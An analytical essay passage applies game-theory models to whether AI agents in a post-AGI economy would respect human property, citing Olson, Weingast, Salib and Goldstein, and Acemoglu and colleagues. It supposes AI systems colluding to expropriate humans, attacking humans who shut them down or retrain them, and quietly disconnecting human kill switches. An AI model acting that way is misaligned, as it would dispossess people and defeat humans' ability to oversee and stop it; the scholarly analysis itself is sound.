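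Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a June newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI, consider giving ordinary people this kind of power. By AGI they mean AI, including robots, that could take over most people's jobs. They arrange proposals for sharing the resulting wealth by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces it:

- With a universal basic income, citizens receive cash. They influence the capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate firms.
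- With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares on citizens' behalf. It can vote them and collect dividends even if a firm moves abroad.
- With universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, so they vote and receive dividends without going through the state. Ruth is already in roughly this position.
- With universal basic capital plus "kill switches", each citizen owns valuable machines or buildings fitted with a device for directing them, shutting them down or even destroying them.

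Trammell and Ho add that control has more than one dimension. A democratically run fund that uses its votes aggressively could give citizens more say over firms than millions of scattered shareholders would have.

The idea for the kill switches comes from the strike, which Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, counts among the usually nonviolent forms of conflict. Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and the welfare state may have flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed literate workers living close together in cities, who could organize large strikes. Once robots do all the work, a strike achieves nothing. But people with kill switches could turn off some of the capital, much as strikers withhold their labor. That would give Ruth back some of the leverage she lost when her work stopped mattering.

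Trammell and Ho present this plan as unfinished. They admit that it might sound cartoonish, and that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure would be immensely risky if done badly. They call the change to existing machinery intrusive and unprecedented. They also think the fear behind the plan may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor is not considered very valuable.

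A switch that only destroys would protect Ruth much better against total seizure than against small losses. If the firm seizes her whole workshop, she loses nothing more by destroying it, so the firm has reason to believe that she will. If a legislature takes 5 percent of her income through a new tax, she would have to give up the other 95 percent to punish the legislature, and few people would believe such a threat. Threatening to turn the machines off for a week, as in a strike, would be a more credible response to a small loss. But a shutdown would work only if many owners took part, because one idle workshop would have little effect on an economy run by AI agents.

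The switches would also cover a shrinking share of production as AI agents built factories without them, even if nobody interfered with the old ones. AI agents would probably install and maintain the switches, which would give them many chances to disconnect one quietly. A hacker who gained control of a million switches could hold the whole economy to ransom.

Trammell and Ho also give reasons for the state to provide such control instead of leaving people to buy it with their basic income. People may underestimate how much they need it, the state might install switches more cheaply than millions of small owners could, and widely held control may protect neighbors as well as owners. Trammell and Ho compare this last point to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects everyone from oppression by the state.

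### One fight between two parties

In the contest over Ruth's house, the firm fights once and never has to deal with the consequences. Repeated dealings change the firm's incentives, though not always in Ruth's favor. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023) study two states that repeatedly choose whether to fight over a resource or settle. War can be destructive and rules out trade between them, but afterward the winner no longer needs to arm. If they settle, they have to keep renegotiating under the threat of war. A firm that expected to argue with humans about land for centuries might therefore prefer to end the dispute by taking the land. Repeated dealings can also give the strong a reason to hold back, as in what Trammell and Ho call a "philanthropic equilibrium", where robot owners cooperate with one another only if each also gives something to everyone else.

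The other large omission is third parties. The worked contest has only two sides, and Piccione and Rubinstein don't let weaker agents form coalitions in their basic model. If a second, equally strong firm defended Ruth and matched the first firm's spending, her chance of keeping the house would rise from about 1 percent to about 50 percent. She would hardly have to fight, but the second firm would need a reason to pay for her defense.

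## Repeated-game models, in which the strong hold back

Under Telser's condition, a firm that could take Ruth's house leaves it alone if it would lose more later than it gains now. Economists study such cases with repeated games, in which the same parties meet many times and can react to each other's past actions. They compare present gains with later losses using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much a gain next period is worth now. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today, and a dollar every year forever, starting next year, is worth $19 today.

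Ruth depends on third parties to impose the later losses, but in the best-known explanation of why the strong hold back, the victim can impose them by stopping production.

### A bandit who settles down

In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China and taxed people heavily. Yet most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang seem to have preferred him to White Wolf, a roving bandit whose army he defeated. The economist Mancur Olson found this puzzling at first, because a warlord robs the same people continuously while a roving bandit soon leaves.

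*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains why the strong hold back, using a ruler and his subjects. The ruler decides how much to take, and the subjects decide how much to produce and invest based on what they expect him to take. People who expect a roving bandit to take everything produce very little. A "stationary bandit", who settles in one territory and keeps other thieves out, gets more by taking only part of what people produce each year.

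Suppose a ruler taxes farmers who would grow 100 sacks of grain if they paid no tax, and who grow one sack fewer for every percentage point of tax. At a rate of 90 percent, they grow 10 sacks and he gets 9. At 50 percent, they grow 50 sacks and he gets 25, which is the most he can get. He leaves them half only because they would work less if he took more.

Ruth's dividends don't depend on her work. The AI agents in her companies produce the same amount whether the dividends go to her or to the ruler, so the tax rate that raises the most money from her is close to 100 percent. That rate would be lower if companies still needed savers like her to pay for new factories, but AI agents that own assets could pay for them instead.

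Olson adds that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax he expects to collect on it during his rule. Suppose Ruth's house is worth $1 million and she pays a property tax of 1 percent a year. A ruler who expects to last ten years would collect $100,000 in tax, but he would gain $1 million by taking the house. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, even a ruler who expected to last forever would value the tax at only $200,000 today. A long reign therefore doesn't protect the house by itself, but it does if other subjects would see the confiscation, fear for their own property and invest less, and if the ruler expects to still be in power when his tax revenue falls.

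AI agents might not be around for long. A model that expects its developer to replace it within a year has a short horizon, like an insecure dictator, unless it cares about what happens to its successor. Similarly, Olson thinks hereditary monarchy helped subjects because a king who cared about his heirs had more reason to care about the distant future.

A ruler who plans far ahead would like to promise never to confiscate anything, since people would then invest more. But nobody can hold an autocrat to that promise, because no judge or other power in the country can overrule him. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises a different doubt, that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximizing business, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao. An AI agent might fit that description better, but this would offer little reassurance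 in Ruth's case.

Olson is more optimistic about rulers who also earn money in the market, such as a democratic majority. They take less because they bear part of the damage that high taxes do to the economy. A group that receives a third of national income stops taking when another dollar for itself would cost the country three dollars. By the same rule, AI agents that received 99 percent of all income would stop when another dollar for themselves would cost the economy about $1.01. They would avoid wrecking the economy to rob Ruth, but they could still take her dividends if doing so barely reduced total income.

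### Trade instead of war

A stronger party may also hold back because it wants to keep trading with the weaker one. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein apply this idea to AI systems that have some chance of overpowering humans but could also lose. They treat humanity as one player and AI systems as another. Each can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently. Shutting down an AI system or retraining it to have new goals counts as a human attack. The table shows what each side gets, with the AI systems' payoff first.

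| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI systems, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring them. The AI systems do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. If they play this prisoner's dilemma only once, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

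Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker can seize the loser's resources, that it is better to attack than to be attacked, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. They admit that other assumptions would produce a different game, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Humans and AI systems can't rule out an attack by signing a treaty, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein suggest many small contracts instead. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If either side cheated, a court could make it pay, as courts do between companies. The AI system would also need property rights, because otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned.

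In the model, each side gains 3 from every honest trade, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the trades come quickly enough. With one trade a year and an annual discount factor of 0.95, even an endless series of trades is worth only 60 today. The total passes 5,000 at about 86 trades a year. For trade to be worth more than an attack, AI systems therefore have to gain roughly 258 a year from trading with humans, or about 5 percent of what they could get by attacking.

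Trade on that scale makes peace worthwhile but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects the other to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein say cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does, but in their final matrix it is best only if the other side cooperates too.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that all of this requires humans to have something to sell. They expect comparative advantage to give human work some value for longer than many people think. An AI agent that can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs may gain by paying Ruth $20 to clean its laboratory, even if it could clean faster itself. But if another machine can do the cleaning for $1, she loses the job. Salib and Goldstein also grant that some very powerful systems might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them.

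Ruth could still rent out her land, but a lease would give an AI-run firm less reason to leave her property alone than her work would. Suppose the firm can earn $50,000 a year from her land and pays her $40,000 in rent. It gains $10,000 a year from the lease but would gain $50,000 by taking the land. A worker's skill is harder to seize, because the worker has to cooperate in using it.

Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted but no right to trade. They conclude that AI systems would have little reason to trust this right, because it burdens humans and gives them nothing in return, so humans would be tempted to withdraw it later. If the roles are reversed, AI agents would be similarly tempted to withdraw Ruth's property rights once she has nothing to sell that they couldn't simply take.

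The evidence that trade promotes peace doesn't settle her case either. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review by Barbieri and Schneider, in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite research finding less violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other, but both groups in those cities had something to sell.

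### A ruler and two groups

If Ruth can't punish the ruler by working less or refusing to trade, someone else has to punish the ruler for her. The political scientist Barry Weingast studied when people would do this.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the defense of rights against a ruler as a coordination problem between two groups of citizens. The ruler first decides whether to violate the rights of one or both groups. The groups then decide simultaneously whether to resist or give in. The ruler loses power if both resist but survives if only one does. He respects their rights, without any outside enforcer, if he expects both groups to resist.

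Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler tries to take 3 from group A each year, and that each group loses 1 if it resists. Group A would accept losing 1 to keep 3, but only if group B resists too. The ruler takes nothing from group B, so in a single encounter group B avoids losing 1 by staying out. Group A foresees this and gives in, so the ruler gets the 3.

In a repeated game, group B may have a reason to help group A. Suppose group A will defend group B in future only if group B helps now. If group B stays out, the ruler can take 3 from it every year starting next year, a loss worth 57 today at a discount factor of 0.95. Paying 1 to avoid that loss is worthwhile. If each group expects the other to help, the ruler leaves both alone.

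But the game has another equilibrium, in which the ruler robs group A every year with group B's consent. Group B doesn't expect any help from group A in return, so it doesn't offer any. The ruler can make this arrangement more attractive to group B by giving it a share of what he takes. Nobody gains by being the only one to act differently, so the robbery can continue indefinitely.

Humans in an AI economy could easily end up as group A, which group B helps only because it may need group A's help later. If AI agents can defeat a predatory ruler without humans, they lose nothing by letting him rob Ruth. Human help might still matter for a while if people controlled the courts, the power plants, or perhaps kill switches of the kind Trammell and Ho describe.

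Weingast uses England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 and 1689 as an example of people agreeing on limits to a ruler's power. Olson emphasizes that none of the victorious groups was strong enough to rule alone, so each did best by accepting a Parliament that included them all, along with independent judges and a Bill of Rights. Most English people couldn't vote for this Parliament. Olson suggests that excluded groups later gained the vote because the people who already had it profited from dealing with them, and because they were hard to suppress. Neither reason applies to Ruth, since dealing with her isn't profitable and suppressing her would be easy.

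### Private punishment and who is needed for it

Even groups that want to help each other have to agree on when to act. If one group thinks a new tax is robbery and the other thinks it is fair, they won't resist together. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) treat this as the main problem that law solves. They examine whether people can deter wrongdoing by punishing it together, without a police force.

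Their model has two buyers and one seller. In each period, a buyer can sign a contract with the seller or refuse, and the seller can benefit itself at a buyer's expense. The buyers can punish the seller only by refusing to deal with it in the next period. Suppose the seller gains 5 by cheating one buyer and loses 3 for each buyer who stays away. The seller still comes out 2 ahead if only the victim stays away, but it has a net loss of 1 if both do, so it then prefers to be honest.

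The buyers can't talk to each other, and each has a private opinion about what counts as cheating. One may object to late deliveries while the other cares only about quality. If each follows her own opinion, their boycotts rarely coincide and the seller can cheat as it likes. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, call this outcome disorder.

The solution is a public institution that classifies each act as a breach or not. It doesn't need to use force. Medieval Iceland, for example, had a Law Speaker who could resolve doubts about the law but no state to enforce his answers. Each buyer joins a boycott if she expects the other to join and if the institution agrees with her opinions often enough to make boycotting worthwhile. Hadfield and Weingast argue that such an institution works best if its rules are clear, stable and general, because buyers can then predict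 its decisions in new cases.

They also argue that the rules can't ignore either buyer, because the seller escapes punishment if one drops out. They call this requirement universality and suggest that it tends to rule out systems of privilege. In a footnote, however, they add that the rules have to protect only the people who are essential to effective enforcement.

Suppose Ruth is a third buyer, and the seller loses only 0.01 when she stays away. The other two can deter the seller without her. If the institution decides that robbing Ruth is not a breach, their own contracts are as safe as before, and they never have to join a boycott for her sake. Protecting her would also burden them very little, because a seller who expected a boycott wouldn't rob her, so no boycott would take place. The two buyers would therefore find either rule acceptable, and Ruth's safety depends on which one is in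 force.

In Weingast's game and in Hadfield and Weingast's, people whose help is needed to punish a breach can insist on protection. Everyone else is protected only if the enforcers treat harm to them as a breach. AI agents could therefore need law, as Assadi argues, and still exclude humans from its protection. This explains much of the disagreement between Assadi and his critics.

Hadfield and Weingast also doubt that a state agency could maintain the rule of law without the cooperation of ordinary citizens. This is good for people living under a human government today, because the government needs their cooperation. In an economy where AI agents do the buying, selling and policing, the cooperation that mattered would come mostly from AI agents.

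### The chance of a breach that would be enough

How likely would the other owners have to be to treat the robbery of humans as a breach? Suppose a taker gains *g* at once. With probability *q*, others treat the taking as a breach and stop trusting the taker permanently. Their trust is worth *t* a year to the taker, and the loss begins next year. With a discount factor of δ, the loss in today's terms is

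L = δt + δ²t + δ³t + … = δt / (1 − δ)

The taker expects to lose *q* times this amount, so taking does not pay if

q × L > g

Suppose total wealth is 1,000, of which humans own 10 and AI agents own the rest. A coalition that includes nearly all the AI agents could seize the 10. Trust is worth 50 a year to the coalition, and the discount factor is 0.95. The loss is then

L = 0.95 × 50 / 0.05 = 950

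and the coalition holds back if *q* is above 10/950, or about 1.05 percent. It would leave humans alone even if it were almost 99 percent sure that nobody would care.

This result depends on a very large loss. At this discount factor, wealth of 1,000 corresponds to an income of about 53 a year, so a loss of 50 a year means the breach permanently destroys almost the whole economy. The table shows results under milder assumptions. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

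| Assumption changed | Loss in today's terms (*L*) | Taking does not pay if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 1.05% |
| Trust returns after five years | 215 | 4.7% |
| Trust is worth 5 a year | 95 | 10.5% |
| The discount factor is 0.5 | 50 | 20% |
| The taker bears 1% of the loss | 9.5 | No value is high enough |

In the last row, one firm seizes all 10 while the whole economy suffers from the loss of trust. The firm gains 10 and loses 9.5, so it comes out ahead even if everyone is certain to see a breach. Olson similarly argues that a typical American lobby, which represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity, has little reason to stop until its demands cost the country at least a hundred times what it gains. A general loss of trust is therefore a weak deterrent against a single firm. The other owners have to punish the firm itself, as the buyers do when they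 boycott a dishonest seller.

The large loss in the first row also fails to protect Ruth if *q* is zero. If AI agents are certain that taking from humans is no sign of danger to themselves, the loss never occurs, however much they value trust. The probability *q* depends on whether other owners would see themselves as possible future victims. As humans' share of total wealth shrinks, both *q* and the gain from robbing them may fall.

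### An agreement that the strong can rewrite

An agreement among the strong could also support the weak, as in the philanthropic equilibrium that Trammell and Ho describe. Suppose ten robot owners each gain 20 a year from cooperating with one another and pay 1 a year to people like Ruth. If one owner stops paying, the others stop cooperating with that owner, who saves 1 but loses 20. So no owner wants to be the only one to stop paying, even if none cares about Ruth.

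Trammell and Ho compare this restraint to paying taxes. A rich citizen who evades taxes faces punishment by a legal system that other rich citizens pay for, and they keep paying because it would punish them too if they stopped. Trammell and Ho therefore see no law of nature against a society that supports unproductive people indefinitely.

But they warn that a shock or a renegotiation could end the philanthropic equilibrium, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. The ten owners could agree to keep cooperating with each other but stop paying. Each would keep its 20 and save 1, and none would have betrayed the others. A shock could also end the payments without any agreement. If the owners suspended payments during a war and found that nobody was punished, they might never resume them.

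Ruth's property rights have the same weakness if nobody needs her help to enforce them. AI agents might punish any single firm that robbed her and still decide together that human titles no longer count. Once they did, taking her house would not be a breach, and *q* would be close to zero.

Such a decision may be hard to reach. Salib and Goldstein point out that law coordinates millions of separate actors around shared expectations, and that coordinated changes to it are slow and difficult. An AI-run firm that stopped honoring human property titles before the others did would risk punishment under the old rule. But a legislature can announce a change to everyone at once and set the date it takes effect, so no firm has to move first.

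## Whether taking from humans would threaten other owners

If a legislature cancelled every title held by a human and confirmed all the others, no AI agent would lose anything that day. AI owners might still start hiding their assets, or they might carry on as before. Their response would depend on the precedent effect, which is the rise in other owners' fear of losing their assets after one owner or group loses theirs. Guive Assadi's case for Ruth's safety requires this effect to exist, though it could be small if a general loss of trust did enough damage.

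### A general rule with one exception

Property law today mostly applies to everyone in the same terms. A homeowner's title to her house and a company's title to its data center depend on the same rules. If a judge voided the homeowner's title without giving a reason, the company would have cause to worry about its own.

Legal theorists disagree about how general a law must be. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagines a king who fails to make law in eight ways, the first of which is deciding every dispute separately, without any rules. Fuller's requirement of generality is only that there be rules. He treats the demand that laws be impersonal and name nobody as a matter of fairness, separate from whether something works as law. By his standard, "no human may own land" qualifies as a rule, since anyone can tell whom it covers.

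The economist Friedrich Hayek (1960) sets a stricter standard in *The Constitution of Liberty*, where he wants laws that don't single out known people and that bind the lawmakers too. He accepts special rules for groups such as the blind or people above a certain age if people both inside and outside the group see the distinction as justified. Humans would almost certainly not accept a distinction that took away their houses as justified, so the rule against human landowners fails Hayek's test.

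Hayek also knew that lawmakers can write a law in general terms and still aim it at one target. His example is a German tariff of 1902 with a special rate for brown or dappled cows reared at least 300 meters above sea level and kept above 800 meters for a month each summer. It favored Swiss cattle without mentioning Switzerland. A legislature of AI agents could target Ruth in the same way by cancelling the shares of any owner who failed to answer a legal notice within one second.

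Both writers are concerned with what law should be like, but AI owners would be trying to predict what happens next, and a rule with an exception could either reassure or alarm them. Adults don't fear losing their votes just because children can't vote, since everyone knows where the line is and the reason for it doesn't apply to adults. A law that lets officials seize the property of "public enemies" is more alarming, because the officials decide who the enemies are. The drafting of the cow tariff could also worry AI owners, because lawmakers who can describe humans without naming them can do the same with last year's AI models.

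How much the owners' fear rises depends on what they believed beforehand. Say they think there is a 5 percent chance that the strongest agents will rob anyone they can, a 15 percent chance that they will rob humans and nobody else, and an 80 percent chance that they will rob nobody. The strongest agents then rob the humans, which rules out the last possibility. The chance that they will rob anyone they can is now

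5 / (5 + 15) = 25 percent,

five times what it was. But if the owners had given a 45 percent chance to the robbery of humans alone, the figure would rise only from 5 to 10 percent. The more natural it already seems to treat humans as a separate case, the less the other owners learn from seeing it happen.

### Lines that everyone can see

Katja Grace reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about how agents would organize a robbery. She argues that raiders would have to fear later raids. Her argument holds even if some raiders are sure of staying on the winning side, because they need a majority and the agents who aren't sure make it harder to assemble one.

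She adds the qualification that an obvious division in society can serve as a focal point for robbers. Before the raid, each agent on the stronger side expects the rest of that side to join, so nobody has to send the messages that would normally expose a plot. After the raid, if no other division is as obvious, the robbery looks like a special case and a natural place to stop.

Grace therefore wants the line between humans and machines to be as blurred as possible, with many kinds of robots, mixtures of robot and human, and trade and friendships between them. She thinks it would be terrible to build a clear division into the system from the start, for example by giving the two groups different laws. The American state laws against AI personhood create such a division. It favors humans today, but AI agents could see it just as clearly if they became the stronger side. A division could also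 appear without legislation if AI agents settled their disputes in private tribunals that worked too fast for people to use, leaving only humans in the existing courts.

Assadi shares the concern about legal status. He notes that rebels in slave revolts have massacred free people indiscriminately, as when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804. He argues that AI agents have an obvious reason to unite as AI agents if the law gives them no rights. Granting them rights would remove that reason, though humans would still be just as easy to identify.

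Assadi's best-known example of a line that moved is the German pastor Martin Niemöller, whose famous words describe how he failed to speak out while the Nazis came for one group after another. According to Assadi, Niemöller first supported Hitler and didn't object to discrimination against people he considered Jews. He turned against the regime when it began targeting Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. The example supports Assadi because the line wasn't where Niemöller had thought it was. But it also supports Grace's qualification, because Niemöller didn't object as long as the line seemed clear and he and his congregation were on the safe side of it.

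### Who can be dropped safely

Egorov and Sonin have worked on two models that show exactly when removing one member of a group endangers the others. Members differ in power in one model and vote in the other. Both models come from research on how political power works without binding promises, including in dictatorships. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists palace coups and the breakdown of the support coalition among the internal threats to a regime.

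*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) describes a group whose members each have a fixed amount of power. Under majority rule, any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can throw out everyone else. The people it throws out lose everything. Those who remain share the wealth in proportion to their power, but they cannot make a binding promise not to throw out more members.

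A group is stable if no subgroup that could win is itself stable. Because this definition refers to itself, it is applied to the smallest groups first. One person alone is stable. Two people of unequal power are unstable because the stronger has more than half of the total and throws out the weaker. Three people are stable if none of them has more than half.

Suppose three AI agents have power 3, 4 and 5. The agents with 3 and 4 could together throw out the one with 5. But the agent with 4 would then beat the agent with 3, so the agent with 3 refuses to join. The weaker agent in any other pair would also be next, so it refuses too, and all three stay. This is the precedent effect Assadi hopes for, and it doesn't require the agents to be kind.

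If Ruth, with power 0.1, joins the three agents, they throw her out and divide her wealth, because they are already stable among themselves. The fear of one another that protects the agents doesn't protect her, since throwing her out puts none of them in more danger than before. Each pair of agents would still break up for the same reason.

A human owner would do better in a smaller group if she had more power. Two agents with power 3 and 4 can't coexist alone, because the stronger would throw out the weaker. If a human with power 2 joins them, she and the agent with 3 together outweigh the agent with 4, so the agent with 3 has good reason to protect her. If her power is only 0.5, the agent with 4 outweighs the other two together, throws them both out and rules alone.

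| Members' power | Who remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three | Any pair would break up next |
| 3, 4, 5 and 0.1 | 3, 4, 5 | They are stable without the fourth |
| 3, 4, 5 and 2 | 2, 3, 4 | They are stable and get larger shares without the 5 |
| 3, 4 and 2 | All three | The 2 stops the 4 from ruling alone |
| 3, 4 and 0.5 | 4 | It outweighs the other two together |

The strongest member loses in the third row, so a member's safety doesn't depend only on its own strength. In the last two rows, the third member is safe only if its power exceeds 1, the gap between the two stronger agents. Even very weak humans could therefore matter if two AI blocs were almost equal. With blocs of 50 and 49.9, humans with 0.2 would keep the larger bloc from ruling alone, and the smaller one would defend them. But few rivals stay that evenly matched for long, and if the larger bloc grew to 50.2,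 it could throw out both the smaller bloc and the humans.

Acemoglu and his colleagues also found that when members have roughly equal power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. Seven similar AI firms could throw Ruth out and stop there, while four would throw out one of their own.

The three agents in the first example might still fear losing their own property later. If the one with power 5 grew to 8, it would outweigh the other two and take everything. But it would do so whether or not the three had robbed Ruth first, so sparing her wouldn't protect the other two.

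### When owners defend one another's wealth

Weak owners have more protection in the model with voting, up to a point. *Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) models a group that repeatedly votes on how to divide a fixed amount of wealth. A new division passes if enough members support it and nobody with a veto objects. It then becomes the starting point for the next round.

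In their first example, four ordinary owners hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. A fifth member holds nothing but has a veto and makes all the proposals. A proposal passes with three votes, and members who would neither gain nor lose vote yes. If the group voted only once, the fifth member could take all 7 units from the two richest owners with the support of the two poorest.

With repeated votes, the two poorest owners refuse to help take the richest owners' wealth. Once the richest owners have nothing, they have no reason to oppose further takings, so the fifth member could use their votes to take the last 3 units from the two poorest.

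This makes precise how one expropriation can lead to another. A robbed owner who keeps a vote becomes a cheap ally for the next robbery. The protection depends on several conditions:

- At least one member has a veto. If nobody has one, the results don't apply.
- Members care enough about the future. With ten units to divide, the discount factor has to be above 11/12, or about 0.92.
- Votes count by head, so a rich owner has no more votes than a poor one.
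- Owners without a veto are safe only in groups large enough to block a proposal, and all the members of a group have to be equally rich. With *n* members and *k* votes needed to pass a proposal, each group needs *n* − *k* + 1 owners.

Any ordinary owner left over after these groups have formed ends up with nothing. In the example, a group needs 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 owners and there are four, so one is left over. One possible final division gives three owners 3 units each, the fourth nothing and the veto holder 1. The three can block any further proposal, so even here, fear of being next doesn't lead them to protect the fourth.

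Richer owners sometimes protect poorer ones because they expect to lose property next. Diermeier and colleagues give an example in which two ordinary owners hold 4 units each, two hold 2 each, and a change needs four votes out of five. If one of the poorer owners loses a unit, the next vote may raise the other poorer owner to 4 and cut one of the rich owners to 1. A rich owner who expects this opposes taking the first unit. After such small losses, the owners who lose next are always at least as rich as the first victim, so poorer owners don't have the same reason to protect the rich. This is mildly good news for Ruth, who would probably be among the poorest owners.

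Stronger legal protection for one owner can make others less secure. Suppose that, in the division of 3, 3, 3 and 0, with 1 for the veto holder, one of the three protected owners also receives a veto. This owner can now block any taking alone and no longer needs the other two, who are too few to defend themselves. In one possible outcome, each of those two falls from 3 units to 1.

Requiring four votes instead of three also hurts one of the three owners. Two owners can then block a change, so they can safely let the third lose everything. By the same logic, a constitution that guaranteed only AI-held titles could hurt Ruth even if it took nothing from her, because AI owners would no longer have to defend anyone else. Raising the majority required for expropriation wouldn't necessarily help her either.

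Wealth in this model is fixed, so a robbery does not make anyone work or invest less. Assadi's argument relies heavily on robbery discouraging work and investment, so the model leaves out one of his main reasons for restraint. It does show that owners may defend one another even when a robbery would not harm the economy.

### Ranked classes of AI agents

In his interview with Filan, Assadi imagined three classes of AI agents above humans. Class A is the least capable and class C the most, and the three divide the work among themselves. If classes B and C robbed the humans, class A would notice that it was now at the bottom and could be next.

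Filan replied that the obvious place to stop was after taking from humans, who would be doing nothing useful. Class A would still be doing something useful, even if the other classes did more, so a rule of taking only from the useless would spare it. Assadi answered that class A may one day become useless while still owning its savings, so it has reason to oppose such a rule.

That is a good answer to the line Filan chose, but robbers who wanted to reassure class A could choose a different one, such as taking only from humans. That line would worry AI agents less, because an agent that might someday become useless still can't become human. The robbers would presumably prefer the line that frightened the fewest of their allies.

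| Who loses their property | Which AI agents might fear being next |
|---|---|
| Humans | Very few, if the definition of "human" is clear |
| Owners who do no useful work | Any that expect to stop being useful |
| Owners below a certain level of ability | Those just above it, if the level may rise |
| Owners too weak to resist | All but the strongest |

Assadi considers a system with property rights for AI agents only. He doubts that the world would split this way, since most possible divisions, even natural ones, don't lead to war. He asks why the opposing sides would be humans and AI agents rather than mixed coalitions or, once humans are fully obsolete, coalitions of AI agents. But a dispute among AI coalitions could end Ruth's ownership. Two rival coalitions might find it convenient to use human land to settle their dispute, since neither would have to give up anything of its own.

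The definition of "human" may be less clear than it looks. Filan said that he would count a digital emulation of a human, like Hanson's ems, as a human. A law that took property from all humans would have to say whether emulations could keep theirs. If they couldn't, some AI agents might wonder how similar to a human an owner had to be for the law to apply. If they could, some people might escape the law by having themselves emulated. But a few hard cases wouldn't stop a legislature from taking the house of someone as plainly human as Ruth.

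The power model mostly supports Filan. In it, an agent doesn't become the next victim just because it ranks right above the last one. If classes A, B and C have power 3, 4 and 5, they can drop a nearly powerless Ruth without endangering A. If C then proposed dropping A, B would refuse because it would foresee C throwing it out next. With power 2, 3 and 4, A would also be equally safe with or without Ruth.

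Under the voting model, Assadi can be right. Suppose Ruth and class A hold 1 unit each, classes B and C hold 3 each, and a veto holder has 2. Each has one vote, and changing the division takes four votes. Ruth opposes any attempt to take her unit, so it passes only if all the others agree. Afterwards she has nothing to lose, and the others can use her vote to take class A's unit. If class A expects this, it votes against taking Ruth's unit. If B or C expects to be next instead, it has the same reason to object.

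This works only because Ruth can vote. If only the AI classes and the veto holder could vote, robbing her would give nobody a new ally for the next robbery and would leave class A's position unchanged. The number of votes required also matters. If three were enough, there would be a stable division in which the three AI classes held 3 units each and Ruth had nothing. It would be equally stable for Ruth, A and B to hold 3 each and C to have nothing. The model doesn't determine who gets left out, so an obvious distinction between humans and AI agents could decide it.

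Counting votes by head would also become difficult, because an AI agent that can copy itself could outvote all of humanity if every copy had a vote.

In both models, everyone knows how much power or how many votes the others have, but real AI agents might not. Class A might believe it had power 2 when the others thought it had 0.5, and seeing humans robbed could be its first evidence of what the others were willing to do. Assadi's argument is strongest in this situation, since even a small doubt about who counts as weak could make many owners nervous.

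Filan gave a real example of a dominant group that seems not to worry about precedent. People kill pigs for food, even though AI systems may one day surpass people by as much as people surpass pigs. If fear of setting a bad example were a strong deterrent, people who expect such systems would be reluctant to eat pork.

Assadi first responded that pigs don't reciprocate. Filan pointed out that the argument for human safety depended on the strong fearing someone still stronger, not on the victim reciprocating. Assadi then said that most people have never thought about later AI systems, whereas AI agents would certainly know that more capable successors were coming. Filan replied that people who work on AI risk have thought about this, and his impression was that most of them still eat meat, though they are vegetarian more often than the general population.

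An impression about diets is weak evidence, and one person's dinner has no noticeable effect on how future AI systems behave. But a single AI firm that robs Ruth also has no noticeable effect on the norm against taking property, so each firm could conclude that its own restraint makes no difference.

### Strikes, wages and mixed firms

Class C might be so strong that it never has to fear that its own property will be taken next. Assadi thinks the weaker classes could still restrain it by striking or asking for higher wages.

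A strike works only if class C needs the weaker agents and can't quickly replace them with copies of itself. The weaker agents would also have to act together and believe that striking made them safer. Once Ruth has lost her house, a strike costs class A its wages and doesn't bring the house back, so it is worthwhile only if it persuades class C to leave class A's property alone.

Higher wages need less organization. Each weaker agent simply asks for more money because its savings are no longer as safe.

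Suppose that in the economy of 1,000 units, the stronger agents take the 10 units that humans own. The weaker agents they employ, who together earn 20 units a year, then ask for higher wages because they fear being robbed too. With a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent extra cost of 1 unit a year is worth 19 units today. The robbery therefore loses money if wages rise permanently by more than 2.6 percent, or about 0.53 units a year (10/19). If the fear fades and wages return to normal after five years, they would have to rise by nearly 12 percent to make the robbery unprofitable.

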